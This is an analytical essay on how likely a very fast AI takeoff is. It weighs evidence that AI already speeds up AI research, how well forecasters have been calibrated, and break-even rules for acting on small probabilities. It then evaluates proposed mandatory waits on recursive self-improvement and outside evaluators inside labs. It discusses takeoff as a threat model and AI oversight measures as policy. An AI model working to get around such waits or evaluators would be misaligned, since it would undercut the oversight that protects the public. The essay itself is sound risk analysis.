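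2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour input must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for months needs still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which roughly matches. The result depends heavily on the second step. The more experiments matter relative to labour, the larger the required speed-up.

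Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's October article on the report, the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Yet on 29 November The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

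Anthropic may have automated more of its research than DeepMind has. DeepMind's position could also have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives researchers, even if the overall effect is small. A direct test of research ability supports the more cautious reading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. But AI could still speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas, so this result doesn't contradict METR's estimate.

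Whichever company is more typical, a 1.7-fold speed-up is evidence about one thing a fast takeoff would need, but it isn't itself a takeoff, and humans still do part of the research.

### Forecasts that held, and forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have done better on the economy. Todd, like most of the others, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An older Open Philanthropy study found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

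Some forecasts of AI capabilities were also fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded six years later that the forecasts had been about right overall.

Heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. Todd judges that they were only slightly early, and that reading "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent site AI Forecast Ledger, shows a worse record, with four of five settled forecasts missing. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The forecast that came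 true was the Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which makes a high failure rate likely.

Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will soon be a bigger test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. The same post expected AI to speed up research engineering inside the leading companies about twofold by early 2027. That was too low if Cotra's tenfold estimate is anywhere near right, so someone who doubts the companies' dates can still underestimate the speed-up.

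The best-documented aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they revised their estimate to about 75%.

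Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, up from a starting point of 72% but below the predicted 85%. The February 2026 grading also put AI's contribution to research speed behind schedule. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to put it five months ahead. AI's contribution to research speed is the quantity most closely related to takeoff speed, and its estimates have changed the most.

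### What one 2.3% event is worth

Suppose either that superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was right or that events they rate at 2.3% really happen 10% of the time. AI's gold medal was 0.10 / 0.023, or about 4.3, times as likely under the second possibility. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 20% chance should raise it to about 52%, which is still well short of proof. Even under a theory that made the gold medal certain, it would be only about 43 times as likely as under the 2.3% forecast.

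Selection weakens the evidence further, since people talk about the Olympiad forecast because it failed. If the tournament had asked twenty independent questions, each with one outcome rated at 2.3%, there would be a 37% chance of at least one of those outcomes occurring even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If such outcomes actually occurred 10% of the time, the chance would be 88%. Learning only that at least one occurred therefore favours the 10% rate over the 2.3% rate by about 2.4 to one. Todd's list raises the same worry, since its thesis is that almost everyone underestimated AI. The tournament's own questions are better evidence than any later list of failures, because their authors chose them in 2022 without knowing the answers.

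The tournament's four AI results can be used to compare specialists with superforecasters. If the questions were independent, the probabilities each group gave to the four outcomes could be multiplied together, and the results would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. If one common cause settled all four, such as language models improving faster than anybody expected, the evidence would be closer to that of the Olympiad question alone, where specialists gave the outcome 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to one.

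The second description is more accurate because the same models took all the tests. If ten such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information on the average error as 1.8 independent questions. Testing calibration at 2% requires hundreds of independent questions.

This also gives a reasonable defence of the forecasters. If the overall speed of AI progress came out at the 95th percentile of reasonable expectations, nearly every capability question would look like a one-in-twenty surprise in the same direction. Alexander reports that some experts deny that AI forecasting has a special problem. But he also says top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. This weakens the experts' case, because each year's forecasters knew about the last surprise and could have corrected for it.

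### Late medians or thin tails

If a forecaster gave 2.3% to an outcome that should have had 10%, the median could have been too far towards slow progress, or the curve could have been too narrow. On a bell curve, a 2.3% tail starts 2.0 standard deviations from the median and a 10% tail starts at 1.28, so the median would have been off by 0.71 standard deviations, or the curve too narrow by a factor of 1.56. Correcting the median changes a takeoff forecast differently from widening the curve. Purely as an illustration, the table applies each correction to the lognormal curve fitted to the July 2025 Metaculus forecast of takeoff length.

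| Length of takeoff | As forecast | Median moved towards faster | Curve widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one day | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Under one month | 4.4% | 16% | 14% |
| Under six months | 21% | 46% | 30% |
| Over fifty years | 6.6% | 1.3% | 17% |

Shortening the median takeoff time from 30 months to about 7 more than doubles the chance of a takeoff in under six months. Widening the curve raises that chance much less, but it raises the chance of a one-day takeoff more than shortening the median does. It also makes a fifty-year takeoff more likely.

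The errors suggest mainly that the median forecasts were too late, because nearly all the large misses on capabilities were underestimates. SWE-bench Verified was an exception, but its forecast was only 7 points too high. One common shock could also push all the results in a single year in the same direction, so repetition across years matters more than the number of questions.

Todd's explanation of the misses fits this too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and Todd often forecast halfway between the two. That uncertainty is a good reason to give a distribution with two peaks. Todd also treated every benchmark point as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes put the median too low, and Todd reports better accuracy after correcting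 them at the end of 2025. FRI's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* found that by spring 2026 both groups on LEAP's panel expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

There is also some evidence of thin tails. In three of Todd's five panel forecasts, the outcome fell, or is on course to fall, inside the stated interval. LEAP usually asks for quartiles, and if these intervals were quartiles, a calibrated forecaster would get about three out of five. But the misses were very large. Someone whose median for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32% would have needed a very long upper tail to allow for 94% by September, and quartiles don't show whether a forecaster had one.

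### From early arrival to fast takeoff

Almost all of these errors are about when AI would reach some level. Takeoff speed is measured by the gap between two such dates. If both dates come two years earlier than forecast, the gap is unchanged, but if progress runs k times as fast as expected, the gap shrinks by a factor of k.

METR's estimate is about pace, so it is more relevant to takeoff length than the Olympiad is. If the forecasters behind the July 2025 Metaculus curve had assumed the old pace, and progress then ran 1.9 times as fast throughout, their median would fall from 30 months to about 16, and the chance of a takeoff under six months would rise from 21% to 31%. The median would fall to six months only if progress ran five times as fast. The rise to 31% is probably too large an adjustment, because anyone who gives a 21% chance to such a short takeoff must already expect AI to speed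 up its own development.

Early arrival can also lengthen a measured takeoff. Question 9062 measures takeoff from the date a system meets the criteria for weak AGI, and AI has done better than expected on the kind of well-defined tests those criteria contain. If weak AGI arrives three years earlier than expected and superintelligence, which needs ability in less testable work, arrives only one year earlier, the takeoff is two years longer. The 15% result on inventing training methods and the unchanged employment figures are both consistent with this uneven progress. Paul Christiano's definition relies on world output, so the relevant record is economic, and there forecasters have not underestimated the pace of change.

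The people who came closest on capabilities do not have a very fast takeoff as their central forecast. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. In February 2026, two of its authors estimated the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence, with a median of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. Their takeoff estimates would be shorter if measured from AGI, which comes after coding automation. Both estimates also predate METR's report, which led the two to bring forward their forecasts for automated research by a year or more.

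## How much weight a decision-maker should give the tail

A decision-maker can use a tail probability without trusting it very far, because a rough estimate is often enough to tell whether the true probability is high enough to justify a particular measure.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs c and averts a loss of L if a takeoff lasts under six months. If p is the probability of such a takeoff, the measure pays for itself on average when

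p × L > c, which means p > c / L.

A measure that would prevent a loss 100 times its cost in a very fast takeoff breaks even if the probability of such a takeoff is 1%. Someone who puts that probability at 3% and someone who puts it at 21% should both take the measure.

The same ten forecasts can give a crowd probability of about 1%, 2% or 7%, depending on whether one takes the median, averages the log-odds or averages the probabilities. The table shows what each figure implies for measures that avert a loss of 100.

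| Cost of the measure | Break-even | If p is 1% | If p is 2% | If p is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Act | Act | Act |
| 1 | 1% | Either | Act | Act |
| 5 | 5% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 10 | 10% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

If the measure costs 1, the pooling rule doesn't affect the decision, because acting at worst breaks even. At a cost of 5, the decision depends on the pooling rule. If 2% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the average is 4.5%, so the better choice is not to act. But if 7% turns out to be right, not acting loses 2 more on average than acting would. A better forecast that showed which figure is right would therefore be worth up to 1, a fifth of the cost of the measure.

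The break-even probability also rises from 1% to 5% if the measure averts only a fifth of the loss. If a measure costs 5 to avert a loss of 100, and also averts a loss of 2 in slower takeoffs, its break-even probability falls from 5% to about 3%. The published takeoff forecasts assume that weak AGI has arrived, so the chance of a fast takeoff also depends on whether weak AGI arrives while the measure is in effect. If a measure lasts three years and the chance of weak AGI in that time is 50%, a 2% forecast becomes 1%.

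The economist Charles Jones (2025) does this kind of calculation for human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In his baseline model, spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. It is zero only when the risk is below about 0.24%.

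To use the probability of a very fast takeoff in such a model, a decision-maker first needs to estimate how much a takeoff would add to the risk of extinction. Suppose a takeoff of under six months would add 5 percentage points. A 21% chance of one would then contribute about 1 point, enough to justify heavy spending in Jones's model. A 1% chance would contribute 0.05 points, which on its own would justify no spending.

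In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published guesses about nuclear war, pandemics and AI into a 1% chance that the average American will die in such a catastrophe within ten years. They don't need the guesses to be accurate, because it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". Writers who dismiss AI catastrophe as speculative tend not to consider whether the risk exceeds such a value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this criticism of a *Nature* editorial, which it says ignores what even an uncertain risk implies about where to put time and resources.

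But forecasters can disagree too widely for the rule to work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) analyzes when a pause in science would be worth the lost benefits. Domain experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year, roughly 150 times the superforecasters' figure. With the experts' figure, a pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the present era is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of life at today's population and living standards. The threshold rises to 19,000 to 90,000 such years with the superforecasters' figure.

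### Adjusting an unreliable estimate

A crowd with no track record on a question will have some error in its figure. One way to allow for the error is to average the figure with a reference estimate on the log-odds scale:

logit(adjusted) = w × logit(crowd) + (1 − w) × logit(reference),

where logit(p) means the log-odds of p and w is the weight on the crowd. If the crowd says 5% and the reference is 1%, the log-odds are −2.94 and −4.60. With equal weights the average is −3.77, which converts back to about 2.25%. With a quarter of the weight on the crowd the result is 1.5%, and with three quarters it is 3.4%. All of these justify a measure that breaks even at 1%, and none justifies one that breaks even at 5%.

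The weight should depend on how large the crowd's errors are compared with the distance between the reference and the truth. If both are bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, with standard deviations s for the crowd's error and r for the distance from the reference, then

w = r² / (r² + s²).

If the crowd and the reference are each typically wrong by a factor of three, they get equal weight. If the crowd is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the reference by a factor of three, the crowd's weight falls to 0.19, and its 5% becomes about 1.4% after weighting. Nobody has measured either error for takeoff forecasts. Errors of a factor of ten look plausible for forecasts well below 1%, because those answers depend so much on the format used to collect them, but less plausible for a forecast near 20%.

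The reference has to describe the same event as the crowd's forecast. The 10% chance AI researchers give to superintelligence within two years of HLMI would be a poor reference for a takeoff of under six months from weak AGI, because both the starting point and the deadline differ. The reference should also come from people or data that did not contribute to the crowd's forecast, and the decision-maker should choose it before seeing the crowd's figure, to avoid picking whichever reference gives the preferred answer. Karger and colleagues suggest comparing forecasters with a range of outside benchmarks, from prediction markets to well-known pundits. No benchmark of past takeoffs exists, so the reference for a takeoff will always be someone's judgment or model.

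A carelessly chosen reference probability badly distorts the combined forecast. If the reference is one in a million, giving it the same weight as the crowd's 5% produces a forecast of 0.02%. A decision-maker who can't defend the reference to within a factor of ten should give it less than half the weight.

The adjustment can go up as well as down. If the crowd says 5% and the reference is 20%, the result is about 10%. There is a good argument for a higher reference on AI capabilities, because top forecasters have repeatedly given low probabilities to advances that then happened. Someone who thinks such events happen about 10% of the time would raise the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal to 4.9%. It is much less clear that the same error affects forecasts of takeoff length, so the case for raising those probabilities is weaker.

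Averaging log-odds treats the crowd and the reference as noisy estimates of a single answer. If the decision-maker instead thinks one of them is right but can't tell which, the expected loss depends on the plain average of 5% and 1%, or 3%. A measure that costs 2.5 is worth taking under the plain average but not under the log-odds average.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some very small probabilities come from an argument instead of a crowd. Suppose an analyst argues that a shortage of computing hardware would hold up any takeoff, and puts the chance of one lasting under six months at 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

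P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the event and A is the argument being sound. If there is a 20% chance that the analyst's argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of a very fast takeoff in that case, the overall probability is 0.1% × 0.8 + 10% × 0.2, or about 2.1%. That is about twenty times the analyst's figure, and it is enough to justify the measure that breaks even at 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the guesses of 20% and 10%, so the result is only as good as those guesses.

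Ord and colleagues give evidence that seemingly solid arguments fail fairly often. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all faced the scrutiny that top journals do. The safety case for the RHIC particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before anybody noticed a flaw in the reasoning. The physics behind that argument was far better established than anything known about takeoffs, so a 20% chance of error in a takeoff argument is not pessimistic.

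One objection is that doubt about an argument could as easily lower the probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but note that when an argument gives an extremely low figure, almost any alternative is higher. The size of the correction therefore depends on the starting figure. If the analyst had said 21%, the same guesses would lower it only to 18.8%, and few decisions would change.

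Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. One reply is that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. That reply doesn't apply to takeoff, because people have described a mechanism for it, the feedback loop in AI research.

A second argument can shrink the correction if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another analyst also reaches 0.1%, by a different method, and also has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then 4%, and the overall probability falls to about 0.5%. If both rely on the same assumption about hardware, the overall probability stays at about 2%.

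Explicit models of takeoff can also help check a crowd's forecast. In the simplest model, if superintelligence is G months of research away at the old pace, and research runs k times as fast on average, the takeoff lasts G / k months. At about twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, six months would cover only a year of progress at the old pace. If the gap is five years, a takeoff of under six months needs research to run more than ten times as fast on average. A forecaster who gives 21% to such a takeoff must think either that the gap is small or that the speed-up will grow a great deal, and can say which of the two they expect.

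In Tadepalli's economic model, 49% of simulated runs produce a self-sustaining acceleration, which gives another check on the crowd's 21%. If a very fast takeoff requires such an acceleration, the two figures together imply that more than two fifths of these accelerations finish within six months. Someone who finds that share too high has a reason to lower the 21%, doubt the 49%, or drop the assumption that a very fast takeoff requires a self-sustaining acceleration.

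Models also make predictions about the near future, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking them. The AI Futures Project's model assigned a probability of under 4% to the research speed-up that METR's estimate suggests has already happened. That estimate is noisy, but it is a reason to give more weight to the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Rules that disagree about small probabilities

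The standard rule is to multiply probabilities by losses, but there are others. The table applies five rules to a measure that costs 5 and averts a loss of 100, when the available estimates of the probability of that loss are 1%, 2% and 7%.

| Rule | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with equal weight on each estimate | Don't act | The average is 3.3%, below the 5% threshold |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | Act | Doing nothing could cost 7 on average, and acting costs 5 |
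| Choose the option with the smallest possible regret | Don't act | Acting could waste 4, and doing nothing could waste 2 |
| Ignore probabilities below one in a million | Same as expected value | No estimate is anywhere near that small |
| Shrink the highest estimate halfway towards 1% | Don't act | The 7% becomes 2.7% |

The best argument for using expected value is that it gives the best total over the many decisions governments make. The usual objections are that a takeoff happens only once and that an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Shulman and Thornley raise the second objection against people who count the loss of all future generations. On that accounting, a government should impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They propose counting only the present generation, and find that this still justifies spending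 much more on reducing risk than governments do now.

The weight a decision-maker should give the tail can also depend on how much extra wealth is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a planner who weighs rapid growth from AI against the risk of extinction. A planner with realistic risk aversion pays a lot to reduce the risk and may refuse to develop the technology if some risk remains. If well-being instead rises without limit as wealth grows, the expected gains can outweigh extinction. An expected-value calculation can therefore favor either building the technology or leaving it alone at the same probability of extinction. This matters less for a modestly priced safety measure, because the planner pays for safety in both cases.

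Cautious rules start from a range of probabilities because a single number hides how little anyone knows. But the best-worst-case rule uses only the top of the range, so one alarming estimate can change the decision no matter how many moderate ones there are. Minimising regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in hindsight, uses both ends of the range. In the table, the two rules lead to opposite choices from the same range.

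Caution can also be a reason not to slow AI, since slowing it could delay its benefits or let a rival state get ahead, and those outcomes have worst cases too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reviews the legal debate. Opponents of regulation, such as McGinnis, argue that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is speculative. Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, but for catastrophic risks he asks regulators only to choose the cheapest effective measures, without requiring the measures to pass a full cost-benefit test. The dispute matters most when probability estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as estimates between 1% and 10% often do.

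Decision-makers can ignore very small probabilities so that huge imagined losses don't determine every choice. Otherwise, a stranger who threatened a large enough harm could get anyone to hand over their wallet, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unlimited loss outweighs any sum of money. But people can make almost any risk disappear under such a rule by dividing it into smaller ones. For example, a decision-maker who ignores anything below 0.1% could split a 1% chance that the takeoff lasts under a month into thirty chances of about 0.03%, one for each day, and ignore them all.

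Serious proposals for such a cutoff concern much smaller probabilities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines collider safety, notes that regulators widely use limits of around one in a million, for example for nuclear waste, and considers whether a global catastrophe needs a limit below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The lowest takeoff figure discussed so far, 0.03% for a takeoff of under a day, is 300 times the one-in-a-million limit, so a decision-maker doesn't need to settle this debate to decide about a takeoff of under six months.

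When a decision-maker compares many risks, the one with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a government ranks 20 risks, each with a true probability of 1%, and its estimates are typically off by a factor of three. The highest estimate will usually be about 7%, and the government will spend too much on that risk. Averaging each estimate with a 1% reference in log-odds lowers the highest to 2.7%, so this adjustment also helps correct the curse. The curse applies to fast takeoff if policymakers noticed that risk because its estimates were alarming.

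A similar selection effect works the other way among AI companies. Shulman and Thornley note that the developers who most underestimate the danger of deploying a system are the most likely to deploy it. If five companies estimate the risk of a system whose true chance of disaster is 5%, with the same typical error, the lowest estimate will usually be about 1.5%. A regulator who relies on the estimate of the company that wants to go ahead should adjust it upwards.

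### Acting early or waiting for a warning

A decision-maker can also wait for a warning sign and act then. This saves the cost of the measure if no fast takeoff is coming, but the warning may arrive too late. If m is the chance that it does, and f is the chance of a false alarm when no fast takeoff is coming, the expected cost of waiting is

p(1 − m)c + pmL + (1 − p)fc,

while acting now costs c. The table uses a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

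| Chance of a very fast takeoff | Waiting is better if the warning comes too late less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% of the time |
| 2% | 45% of the time |
| 7% | 12% of the time |
| 21% | 3% of the time |

A person who believes the 1% figure can afford an unreliable alarm, but someone who believes the Metaculus figure needs a nearly perfect one.

Suppose a decision-maker treats the arrival of weak AGI as the warning and waits for it before responding. On the lognormal curve fitted to the July 2025 Metaculus forecast, a response that takes three months to organise would be too late in 59% of very fast takeoffs (those under six months), and a one-month response would be too late in 21%. With a three-month response, waiting would be the worse choice at every probability in the table except 1%. A one-month response would make waiting better at 2% too, but not at 7%.

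Three months would be fast for a legislature to act. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a call for a slower pace of AI development. Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement, though the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

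An earlier warning would help, and the most relevant one is a rise in the speed of AI research. Karger and colleagues recommend watching several indicators that are strongly connected to the long-run outcome and overlap little with each other. They also expect forecasters who update well over short periods to be more useful than those who take a long view. A trigger based on one indicator would be unreliable. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a rule set to take effect at twice the old pace could be triggered or not on the same evidence. Setting the trigger lower would bring more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, waiting would be better at a 2% probability only if the warning came too late less than 25% of the time.

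The best argument for waiting to act is that people learn in the meantime. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. Amodei thinks current models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument for acting early is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about issues ranging from new weapons to the treatment of digital minds. A government that waits for the first of these decisions before acting would have little time to deal with the rest.

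A decision-maker can also prepare a response early, so that it takes less time to carry out later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. At a 2% chance of a very fast takeoff, cutting the response time from three months to one lowers the expected cost of waiting from about 1.3 to 0.5. If the preparation costs 0.1, preparing and then waiting still has a lower expected cost than acting now, which costs 1. The same holds at 1%. At 7%, preparing and waiting would cost about 1.7, so acting now is better. With these figures, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of a very fast takeoff is between about 0.3% and 3.7%.

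### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a concrete proposal for slowing a takeoff. It calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The proposal combines early action with a trigger, since a short wait would already be in force when a warning came.

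The wait would directly lengthen a takeoff. If a takeoff needs six generations of models and progress stops during each wait, waits of 60 to 90 days add 12 to 18 months. A takeoff that would have lasted three months would then last at least fifteen, and a very fast takeoff would be impossible. If two generations are enough, the waits add only four to six months. The added time would also be shorter if companies kept making progress with their older models, which the rule would allow.

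Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security research can go ahead. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Six generations would give the world 84 extra days, and Häggström expects them to end in catastrophe. Häggström argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its competitors do not.

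Amodei opposes a full stop. He argues in the essay that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. According to Parekh, Amodei also thinks that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait by one company prevents less of the loss than a wait by all of them, because the fast takeoff could happen at a competitor instead. Häggström's reply would be persuasive to someone who thinks continuing would probably lead to catastrophe. How much one company can achieve by stopping alone matters much more to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent.

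Whether mandatory waits are worth their cost depends heavily on quantities other than the tail probability, as a break-even calculation shows. Suppose the waits last a year in total and cost 1% of one year's GDP, or about $850 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the waits are worth that cost if they lower the average person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. If they would lower the risk of death in a very fast takeoff by 1 percentage point, they break even when the probability of such a takeoff is 0.85%. Estimates of 1%, 2% and 7% would therefore all support requiring the waits.

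But AI might save lives, and the waits would delay that. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. According to Shulman and Thornley, about 6.5% of Americans will die over the next decade from causes other than a global catastrophe, or roughly 0.65% a year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and the waits postponed this by a year, the break-even probability would rise from 0.85% to about 7.3%. Estimates of 1% and 2% would then count against the rule, 7% would be just below the threshold, and the 21% from Metaculus would still support the rule. If the waits lowered the risk of death in a fast takeoff by 5 percentage points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 1.5%. The effect of the waits is at least as uncertain as the probability of a fast takeoff.

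David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a different objection. VandeHei and Allen report that he called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't, especially those that make many small custom models. But according to Parekh's summary of the plan, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anybody can download and modify. Extending the rules to those models would address that worry but strengthen Sacks's objection.

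In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) sees a more basic obstacle in how few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This distrust affects the forecasts as well as the rules, because the best evidence about research speed comes from the same companies. Amodei's plan would address part of the problem by placing outside evaluators in the companies with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors already work inside banks. The evaluators could also provide the early warning that a trigger needs. If their reports cut the chance of a late warning from 59% to 21%, they would help as much as shortening the response from three months to one.
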